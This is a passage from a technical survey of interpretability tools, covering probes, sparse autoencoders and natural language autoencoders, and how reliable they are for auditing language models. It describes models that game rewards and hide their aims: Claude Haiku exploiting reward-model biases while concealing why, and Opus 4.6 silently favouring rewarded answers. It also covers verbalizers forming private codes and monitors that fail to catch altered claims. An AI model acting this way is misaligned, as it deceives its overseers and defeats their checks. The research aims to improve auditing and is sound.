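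A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but the probe's success may be partly genuine. Random weights still give each word its own list of numbers, so a sentence containing "awful" has a different average from one without it. A probe can learn from the labels that this difference goes with bad reviews, and so decode sentiment from random BERT even though training did not put that information there.

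The paper distinguishes four problems that people tend to group together as fragility:

- **Estimation error:** The result depends on the random seed, the sample or the analyst's choices, or the analyst ran many tests without a correction.
- **Misspecification:** Even the best description of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a linear probe looks for a property that the network encodes non-linearly.
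- **Non-identifiability:** Several incompatible descriptions fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** The researcher measures one thing and reports another, for example by citing decodability as evidence that the network computes a property.

It attributes the random BERT result to the first and last of these, and considers non-identifiability the deepest problem. In probes and SAEs, non-identifiability mostly arises because many classifiers or dictionaries fit the same data, so the remedy is to restrict which ones are allowed. In circuits, it mostly comes from overdetermination, and the remedy is to use more varied interventions.

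The paper also proposes a test that compares the trained network with random ones. A researcher measures a score T_obs on the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then randomizes the weights B times, trains a new probe each time and counts how many of the random networks score at least as high:

p̂ = (1 + number of random networks with T ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, p̂ is 1/101 (about 0.0099) if none matches the trained network and 6/101 (about 0.059) if five do. Even with 20 random networks, p̂ can be below 0.05.

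Three experiments, each with 100 random networks, show how much a probe's result depends on what it is compared with. In the first, probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random BERTs at any layer, although the gap between trained and random grew in later layers. In the second, probes for parts of speech beat those on random networks only in the middle layers.

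The third experiment tested whether a probe on Pythia-160M could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input, and randomized the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained model did slightly better than the randomized models, and by its final layers the gap was about 25 times the randomized models' standard deviation.

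Given these results, this probe's accuracy is not evidence that training added information about sentiment to BERT, though the trained model may still contain such information. What the comparison tests also depends on what the researcher randomizes. Keeping Pythia's trained embeddings tested whether the later layers added geographic information to them. Random embeddings would have tested whether Pythia learned any geography at all from training.

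A low p̂ is evidence that a random network would not have done as well, but it doesn't show that the network uses the property or that the researcher has named it correctly. A high p̂ can also mislead if training has made the activations harder to read, as may have happened with the alignment maps.

### Automatic labels for features

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers usually use a language model. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, gave one copy of GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activated a feature most strongly, and it wrote a short description of the feature. They gave a second copy the description and 100 new passages, 50 that activated the feature and 50 random ones that didn't, and it predicted which ones activated the feature. The description's score was the share of correct predictions.

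In other versions, the second model judges whether the right words are highlighted in a passage, or predicts how strongly the feature responds to each word. All versions test whether the label predicts when the feature is active, but not what the feature does to the network's output.

A label can pass a test while naming only a correlate of what the feature responds to. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe a feature from a network whose weights were all random. In the examples that activated it most strongly, the feature responded to the word "Christian", twice in the name Hans Christian Andersen and once in a passage about Christian leaders. The automatic label described proper nouns and words "often related to religion or technology".

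Suppose the label had just been "words related to religion", and a test used 50 activating passages, 40 of them about religion, and 50 random non-activating passages, 2 of them about religion. A model using the label would classify 40 + 48 = 88 of the 100 passages correctly. If the 50 non-activating passages had all been about mosques and prayer, it would have classified only 40 correctly. Random passages make the test easy because they seldom include the near misses that would expose a wrong label.

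A label can also cover inputs that the feature doesn't respond to. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes earlier work on a feature for words starting with L, which may fail to respond to "lion" if the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. The label "starts with L" would score well on most passages but be wrong about words like "lion".

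### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights, some of which kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so the same word never had the same embedding twice. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote and tested labels for 100 features per SAE.

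Label scores in the noise control were close to chance. Trained and random models scored much closer to each other than to the control, especially in the larger models, and reconstruction measures showed a broadly similar pattern. An average label score therefore can't show that an SAE has found something the network learned.

One likely reason is that language is already sparse, since any passage contains few of the words and topics it could contain. If an input x is a sparse mixture of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. The feature directions change, but the same few entries of z stay active, so an SAE can still find the features. Heap and colleagues showed in toy models that this structure can also survive a random network with non-linear steps, and that random networks may even make activations sparser. They did not determine which effect explains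 the results for Pythia.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the average scores had missed. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In random networks, features mostly responded to one word or a few, and this didn't change in later layers. In the trained model, activity spread over more words in later layers, and some features responded to many different words and still had accurate labels. So the result counts against the usual scores more than against SAEs. They also mention a study of chess in which SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from a trained network than from a random one.

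Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite experiment by keeping the trained network and randomizing parts of the SAE. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder's weights stayed at their random starting values, so the texts that activated each feature were largely random. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

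To measure reconstruction, they used the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the mean activation, so an SAE that always output the mean would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. A fully trained SAE scored 0.85 and its soft-frozen version 0.79. The average label scores for another SAE design were 0.90 and 0.88.

The soft-frozen comparison is less damaging than it looks. At a cosine of 0.8, a direction of length 1 can rotate about 37 degrees and gain a learned component of length 0.6, which is a lot in a space with 2,304 dimensions. The fully frozen versions are better controls, and their FVE was only 0.58 and 0.60. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7. Some tests still failed to distinguish frozen SAEs from trained ones. When only the single best feature was used to recognize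 a concept such as sentiment, an SAE with a frozen decoder matched the trained one's accuracy of 0.70. With so many features, some will match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a mixture of about 20 features out of 3,200. Some features were common and others very rare, as in language. Four SAE designs reached an FVE of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The exact figures may not carry over to real language, which is more complex because its features don't occur independently as they did in this test. But the test does show that an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well from mostly wrong features.

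### Training the instrument again

If an SAE finds the features that a network really has, another SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order for both, and varied only the random starting weights.

Two SAEs can list the same features in different orders, so Paulo and Belrose paired the features to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of features were shared. For a larger SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and on average about 35% of the features in each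 of the nine appeared in none of the others.

Some features that appeared in only one SAE weren't noise. One was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the label scored 0.865, while the feature's nearest partner in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words. The overlap between SAEs grew with more training and shrank with larger dictionaries. The older ReLU design was more consistent than TopK, but TopK recovered the most features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, so consistency doesn't guarantee correctness.

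Changing the dictionary's size also changes the features. Leask and colleagues argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that SAE features are not basic units. According to Paulo and Belrose's summary of the evidence, one feature in a small SAE may split into several more specific ones in a larger SAE, and an SAE trained on another SAE's features can divide them further.

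A larger study suggests that much of the variation between seeds comes from the choice of axes. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each SAE's features reappeared in the other SAEs. The average was about 75%, higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the network, dictionary size and matching rule were different. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

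Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often. Automatic labels for unstable features tended to describe spelling or punctuation, and 38.9% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% of the labels for stable features.

The unstable features didn't recur individually, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. The simple layer with two numbers and a sum was ambiguous in the same way, because both sets of axes covered the same plane. A researcher could therefore report the region with more confidence than any single feature in it.

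Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, turns this kind of comparison into a requirement for any trained model that people use as a measuring instrument. Let m₁ and m₂ be any two models that the training procedure could acceptably have produced, o an observation and c the context. Leaving out some notation, the measurement is stable if

m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

for all such models, observations and contexts. The sign ≈ allows for permissible changes of scale. Because the definition compares models with each other, no test of a single trained model can establish stability, however accurate the model is. This is much like Regnault's demand that thermometers of one type agree.

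Žliobaitė's example is a pair of models that estimate temperature from partly different sets of air-quality sensors. On data from a later period, they had similar average errors, and added noise affected them about equally, but the difference between their readings changed systematically with the temperature. Žliobaitė counts both models as acceptable because they aim to measure the same quantity, though one could object that different sensors make them different instruments, which is a bigger change than a new random seed. When the models disagree, stability alone is no reason to call either one correct. These two could be checked against the recorded temperature in the data, but nobody has a comparable record of a language model's true features.

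Agreement between SAEs would not be enough either, just as agreement was not enough for Regnault. A feature that responds to one common word could reappear in every SAE because the word is common, whatever the network does with it.

### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Žliobaitė similarly accepts that a model can fail the stability test and still be a good predictor. The pragmatic defense of circuits thus applies to features too, since two different dictionaries can both help people predict and steer behavior.

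Korznikov and colleagues' experiments both support and limit this defense. They used the RAVEL benchmark, which tests whether changing some features can change one fact and leave others alone. For example, the researchers take the features for "Paris", train a program to choose which ones to replace with their values for "Tokyo", and turn the result back into an activation. The edit succeeds if the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The fully trained SAE scored about 0.72 and the soft-frozen one 0.73. With a completely frozen decoder, the score was still between 0.57 and 0.62.

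Steering can work without a unique set of features, or even a fully learned one, so successful steering is weak evidence that a feature is one of the network's own units. Some of the success comes from the program that learned which features to replace.

The defense does work for claims about what a particular edit does. If strengthening a feature makes a model refuse more requests, that remains true even if another SAE has no such feature, though only for prompts like those tested. The defense also works for claims that a feature detects something, provided that researchers have checked similar inputs that should not activate it. For example, an engineer who wants to flag legal citations doesn't need to know whether the network has a unit for them.

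Changing a model's output by strengthening a feature doesn't show that the network itself is divided up the way the autoencoder's dictionary is, or that the feature's label correctly describes what it represents. For example, if strengthening a feature labeled "deception" makes a model say false things, the feature might still represent fiction or role-play, which would have the same effect.

Claims that something is absent are the hardest to verify. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that a complete list of a model's features would let researchers confirm that it will never lie. An auditor who finds no deception feature in one SAE cannot conclude that the model does not represent deception, because an SAE trained from another seed might contain such a feature.

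## Text explanations produced by copies of the model

Probes and SAEs return numbers, which someone has to label. A verbalizer writes its explanation in ordinary English, which is much more convenient for an auditor. But it is harder to train, because rewarding true statements about a network's internals requires knowing which statements are true.

### Two reporters with the same training data

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research nonprofit, explained this difficulty in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the system may represent the theft internally, but a person watching the screen would see nothing wrong.

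The researchers want to train another model, the reporter, to read the system's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people think they know the answer. The reporter might translate what the system represents about the diamond into words, or it might predict what a person watching the camera would believe.

| What happened | Translator | Predictor of human beliefs | Human label |
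|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it and left an empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief took it and left a picture | No | Yes | Yes (wrong) |

The translator and the predictor of human beliefs give the same answers whenever people are right, so no number of such cases can tell the two reporters apart. If the training data includes a mistaken human label, the predictor scores higher than the translator. Adding fakes that people have detected would penalize the predictor, but training could then produce a reporter that predicts the beliefs of a more careful person.

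A verbalizer trained on labeled answers has the same problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Anthropic, May 2026) points out that such verbalizers can learn only from activations whose contents researchers already know something about. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no labels, because its reward depends on whether another model can rebuild the activation from the text.

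### How an NLA learns to write

An NLA consists of two copies of the network under study. The verbalizer is a full copy. It receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go, and it writes a short explanation. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the explanation, and a final linear step turns its own last activation into a guess at the original. Training works as follows:

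1. The researchers cut pieces of text at random points and record the target network's activation at the last token.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each piece of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next.
3. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This is the warm start.
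4. The verbalizer writes new explanations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write text that leads to a small error, while the reconstructor trains on the same text to reduce its errors. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its style after the warm start.

In step 2, Claude sees only the text, not the activation, so its lists are guesses about what the network might be doing. The researchers needed these lists because an untrained verbalizer wrote nonsense, since it had never received an activation in place of a word.

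The reward is −‖h − AR(z)‖², where h is the original activation, z is the explanation and AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the same score that Korznikov and colleagues used for SAEs. If always guessing the mean activation gives an average squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

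The FVE compares activations with activations, and the meaning of the text doesn't enter into it. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "cat" wherever it should write "dog" and the reverse, and the reconstructor had learned to switch them back. The score would be the same. More generally, let π be any reversible rule for rewriting texts, and write AV(h) for the verbalizer's explanation of h. Then

AR(π⁻¹(π(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

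A pair of models that uses the rewritten texts therefore has the same reconstruction error as the original pair. Which pair training produces can only depend on the warm start, the style penalty and what is easy for the two models to learn. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers' output became garbled even as the FVE rose.

Anthropic's researchers checked whether their finished NLAs had developed a hidden code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to use the ordinary meaning of the text. They also tested explanations in five settings where they could predict what an activation would contain. Performance improved during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6. A language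 model that only read the original input would probably do well on all five tests, so these results mainly show that longer training makes the text more informative.

### Editing the text to change the model's behavior

The best evidence that NLA text relates to something the model uses comes from editing that text. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 received the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it would normally follow with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had begun the second line, the NLA's explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

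The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into activations, and the researchers took the difference, Δ. They then added this difference to the model's real activation h at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one comparing the character's hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

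The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might just have made the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often than with a random change. However, the behavior depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

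In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) suggest a weaker reading of the reward experiment. The change carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The experiment would then show that the altered state affects the choice, but not that the state was a belief about rewards. It is also unclear how much the verbalizer contributed, since the reconstructor might produce an equally effective change from two texts about rabbits and mice that a person wrote without any activation to describe. Using such texts as a control would help separate the accuracy of the explanation from the reconstructor's ability to turn words into useful directions.

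Some NLA findings don't depend on trusting the text. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the other language well before the model used it, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples. In another case, the researchers used a different method to check an explanation suggesting that the model had relied on a cached answer.

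The researchers report that the NLA's explanations often contain false claims about the input, at a rate that stays roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recur at several positions in the input are more often true. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular sentence, and the verbalizer could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Each NLA in the study covers only one layer. The researchers recommend reading the explanations for themes and then testing any hypothesis by other means.

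### Starting from false guesses

If the reward pushed an NLA towards true explanations, the quality of Claude's guesses shouldn't matter much in the end. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one NLA in the usual way. For another, they told Claude to replace its guesses with false statements. Claude wrote, for example, that a Latin American textile craft originated in fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

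| Guesses used for the warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that began with false statements almost matched the ordinary NLA in reconstruction, but its claims were still about a tenth as likely to be plausible. Training after the warm start also made the ordinary NLA's claims less plausible. "Plausible" here means true of the input text or the world, since the researchers could not check claims about the network itself.

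Claude Opus 4.8 judged the explanations of 1,000 new texts by splitting them into claims and scoring each claim. A Claude model had also written the guesses, so the judge and the writer may share some errors. Denamganaï notes that the experiment doesn't establish whether a language model is a valid judge of plausibility. These are reasons for caution about the exact percentages, but shared errors seem unlikely to explain a tenfold difference between two NLAs scored by the same judge.

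The false statements could still carry useful information. Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when everything else was false, and those words matter a great deal for reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false details may also have varied with the text in regular ways that a reconstructor could learn, as in the example of swapping "cat" and "dog".

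In another run, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. The verbalizer reliably repeated it after the warm start, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. A sentence that appears in every explanation doesn't help distinguish activations, and it uses up part of the 150-token limit. The reward therefore removed useless text, but it had little effect on false text that helped with reconstruction.

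This was a small model with a modest training set, but larger NLAs also make many false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of their claims were unsupported or contradicted by the input. Yet a language model that was given only the explanation could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. An explanation can therefore be informative about the text even when most of its details are wrong. For example, given a passage about a singer's stage name and real name, the Qwen NLA correctly indicated that the subject was someone's real name but invented several names.

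Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs for three open models. False claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas the rate of false claims in Anthropic's Claude NLAs stayed about the same. The two results don't directly conflict, because the models and judges differ. Neither is evidence that better reconstruction makes individual claims more accurate.

### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

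A witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to find the right person, while being wrong about the color of the suspect's coat. Denamganaï measured this difference for the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. He used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human monitor and scored an explanation c of activation h by

score(c, h) = cos(AR(c), h)

where cos is the cosine similarity. The reconstructor has an advantage over a person, because it trained alongside the verbalizer and the score uses the real activation.

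For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the NLA's explanation of the activation with its explanations of activations from eight other conversations. The right explanation scored higher in all 320 comparisons. He then had another language model write versions of the right explanation with one, two or four claims changed and nearly all the wording kept. One version changed "trademark" to "copyright". The original scored higher in only 56% to 64% of these comparisons, where chance is 50%. For versions with one changed claim, the figure was 60%, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, which includes chance.

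The changes were too small to affect the reconstruction much. Changing one claim in an explanation increased the angle between the rebuilt and real activations by 0.06 degrees on average, compared with nearly 24 degrees for using an explanation of another conversation. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased the angle by 1.78 degrees. So a true explanation in new words scored worse than a false one in almost the same words.

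Denamganaï's labeling has a weakness because it assumes that the NLA's original explanation was true. Lek and colleagues found that about 93% of the claims from Anthropic's Qwen NLA were unsupported or contradicted. If "trademark" was already wrong, changing it to "copyright" replaces one false claim with another, and a good monitor should not score either one higher. Some of the comparisons may therefore have had no right answer, which would push the success rate towards 50%. The small angles are more convincing evidence, because they show that changing one word hardly affects the score, whether or not the original word was correct.

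Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar result by changing claims one at a time and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. Of 1,517 specific claims in explanations from a released Qwen NLA, about 2% affected the score by more than the chosen threshold. This is a lower bound, since a related check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The NLA's overall score was still high. It stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto hid the content words, so it seems to depend on the explanation's general meaning rather than on particular facts.

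Dingeto also trained NLAs on artificial stories and market listings whose contents he knew exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed what he calls private codes, which are false wording that the reconstruction depended on. For example, a verbalizer could use the wrong color to convey something else about an activation, as long as the reconstructor had learned the convention. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the output fell from between 53% and 89% to between 8% and 23%, while real claims still affected it.

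Large NLAs don't seem to rely much on such codes. Anthropic's tests with paraphrases and French support this, as does Denamganaï's finding that when an outside model rewrote an explanation, the typical rebuilt activation moved only 2.1% as far as it would if the explanation were replaced with one from another conversation. However, about 5% of rewrites moved it by more than 25%, and nobody could tell which ones by reading them. Private codes are possible under the standard training method, but the false claims in released NLAs are probably more due to the reward responding weakly to details.

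### Pointing to a state and saying what it does

The tests so far have concerned claims about the input, which researchers can check by reading it. Auditors are more interested in claims about what an internal state does, such as whether it makes a model hide something. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction cannot verify such claims, even in principle.

They give the example of an explanation stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second describes its role. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the first part alone, the second can be deleted without lowering the score. It could also be replaced with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only if the new wording changed the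 rebuilt activation.

Šekrst and Geld relate this to the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and how it presents that thing. "The Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both refer to Texas. If a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, only the second phrase indicates how the model got from Dallas to Texas. A reconstructor that recovered just the idea of Texas would give both phrases the same score. Saul Kripke similarly argued that a description can fix what a term refers to without giving its meaning, as "the length of the metal bar in Paris" did for "one metre".

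One could object that descriptions of a state's role do affect reconstruction, since changing "rewarded" to "penalized" changed the rebuilt activation enough to alter the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld reply that such words improve the score by moving the rebuilt activation to the right place, whether or not what they say is true. They interpret one of Anthropic's findings the same way. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the input also hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. One would expect this pattern if the score depends on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, and true claims merely tend to bring it closer.

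This argument shows that a high FVE can't prove what a state does. The score could still be some evidence, since true descriptions might be easier for the models to learn. The experiment with false guesses suggests that any such tendency is weak for claims about the input. There is no comparable test for claims about a state's role.

The usual answer is to treat NLA text as a source of hypotheses and check them independently. Šekrst and Geld agree, but they think independent checks are missing in the cases that matter most, such as hidden aims and strategic deception. One of their examples is evaluation awareness, where a model represents that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers looked at NLA explanations for 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any explanation mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of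 those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

The researchers couldn't directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so they changed conditions that should affect that belief. The NLA measure generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards activations from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, and fell when they steered it away. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only that a prompt looks artificial could produce the same results. This objection is reasonable for the comparisons between prompts but less convincing for the steering experiment, because those activations came from matched prompts that differed in whether they mentioned testing. However, steering may have added the idea of testing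 to an activation for the verbalizer to read out. In that case, the result would show that the verbalizer can detect the idea, but not that the unsteered model had the belief.

### Whose knowledge the text contains

A verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it contains much of the same knowledge. Suppose the target model is given a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the verbalizer's explanation mentions Austin. The verbalizer may have decoded "Austin" from the activation, or it may have decoded only "Dallas" and "capital" and inferred the answer itself. The explanation would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show by itself whether the target had reached the answer.

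Researchers call information about the target privileged if it isn't available from the target's input or the verbalizer's own knowledge. In 2025, Millicent Li and colleagues asked whether verbalizers convey such information. According to Denamganaï's summary, they found that a system could solve existing verbalizer benchmarks from the input text alone, and that verbalizers often reported their own knowledge instead of the target's. A high score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show that the verbalizer needed the activation.

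Other results are more favorable. Denamganaï also describes work on activation oracles, verbalizers that answer a researcher's questions about an activation. Karvonen and colleagues found that these could recover secrets that a target model had learned in training and that appeared nowhere in the conversation. The disagreement is partly about which tasks count. Verbalizers may often guess from the input when that is enough, but still be able to read some information from activations when it isn't.

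A finding by Audrey Anurin, cited by Denamganaï, gives further reason to doubt NLAs. One model's reconstructor can use explanations written by another model's verbalizer, though this loses roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Anurin concluded that much of the reconstruction comes from sensible summaries of the preceding text, which would be useful to any reconstructor. That would also explain why NLA explanations are so good at identifying conversations.

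Someone could ask the model directly whether it thinks it is being tested, instead of using the NLA. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* gives two reasons to prefer the NLA. First, a model answering a follow-up question can reread the whole conversation and notice things it missed before, while the verbalizer has only one activation. Second, the model might lie, while training rewards the verbalizer for encoding the activation fully. The researchers call the first reason speculative, and they accept elsewhere that a verbalizer might make its own inferences. Šekrst and Geld add that a full encoding could identify a state completely and still be wrong about its role.

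Text explanations produced by copies of a model have been compared with people's introspective reports. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Many people did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. These reasons sounded much like those for real choices, and the researchers knew the reasons were wrong only because they had recorded the original choice. Later work found that people's reports drew on both real information about their decision and misleading feedback.

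Psychologists responded by choosing more carefully which reports to use. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished reporting information a person is already attending to from explaining why the person did something, which takes further inference. Researchers can make a similar distinction for a verbalizer, although it isn't a person reporting on an ongoing task. Evidence that it can correctly read "Dallas" from an activation is not evidence that it can explain how the model used "Dallas".

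### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto's proposed repair changes the target network instead of the verbalizer. His method, RECAP, chooses some content in advance, such as whether each of 64 words appeared recently in the text. It adds small linear classifiers that try to read this content from one layer while the network is training. The combined objective is

loss = language-modeling loss + w · classifier loss

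where w sets how much the classifiers matter. The labels come from the text itself, so they don't depend on the NLA. After training, Dingeto discards these classifiers and fits new probes to check that the content is still there, because the original classifiers and the network could have adapted to each other.

He tested the method on Pythia-160M. A new verbalizer trained on the RECAP version was right about 44% of the words it mentioned, compared with 6% for a control model. Two other versions gave similar results. The verbalizer still missed most of the words that were present. Probes did much better than the text. Given a true claim and a false one from the verbalizer, a probe ranked the true claim higher 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the control. The training penalty was too small to distinguish from zero with 64 words but noticeable with 512.

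Dingeto also tested the probe on explanations in which true words had been replaced with false ones, chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. This removed about 87% of the score penalty for false claims, but the probe on the RECAP model still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, while the control's probe was at chance. An auditor could use the verbalizer to suggest claims and the probe to check them.

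RECAP only works for content that someone thought to include in the training. The RECAP probe did no better than the control probe on words left out of training. The method also has to continue during later training, or the content becomes harder to read within a few hundred steps. Dingeto also notes that the network may not use the content. When he replaced it in the activation, the model's behavior hardly changed. RECAP makes some claims about what an activation contains easier to verify, but an auditor looking for a hidden aim would need labels for that aim during training.

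### Rewarding information that reconstruction misses

Lek and colleagues keep the target network fixed and change the reward. Suppose an activation H can point right, left, up or down with equal probability, and an explanation correctly states that it is horizontal. This rules out two of the four possibilities. But if the reconstructor has to return a single activation u, the explanation doesn't help. When H and u both have length 1, the expected error is

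E‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2u·μ

where μ is the average of the remaining possibilities. The smallest possible value is 2 − 2‖μ‖. With all four directions, the average is zero and the best error is 2. With only right and left, the average is still zero and the best error is still 2. The verbalizer gets no reward for true and useful information.

In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor uses the explanation to remove noise from a noisy copy of the activation. For example, if the activation points right but the noise makes right and up look equally likely, the best guess without the explanation is between them. The word "horizontal" in the explanation rules out up, so the guess moves closer to the true activation and the error falls. The reward can then depend on the whole range of activations that fit an explanation, not just their average.

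On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, Flow-NLA kept substantial gains in how useful the explanations were. False claims increased less than with the ordinary reward, and the explanations had fewer writing defects. The method still doesn't compare the text with the input, so Lek and colleagues caution that it may reward unsupported wording. Adding that comparison would penalize false claims about the input but also encourage the verbalizer to describe the input instead of the activation.

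Denamganaï suggests training the NLA to prefer true explanations to closely matched false ones. The reconstructor's output may already contain some of the information needed. A small probe on that output could tell original explanations from superficially altered ones 90% of the time, compared with 53% for the usual cosine score. He has not yet tried the probe on explanations whose claims had been changed. This training would also need reliable labels, and for claims about hidden aims, getting those labels is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

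### Judging explanations by what auditors find

Researchers can also evaluate NLAs by measuring whether they help an auditor reach a correct conclusion, which doesn't require scoring individual sentences. Anthropic's researchers did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained in earlier work to have a hidden aim. Its training included made-up documents about an Oxford study listing 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why.

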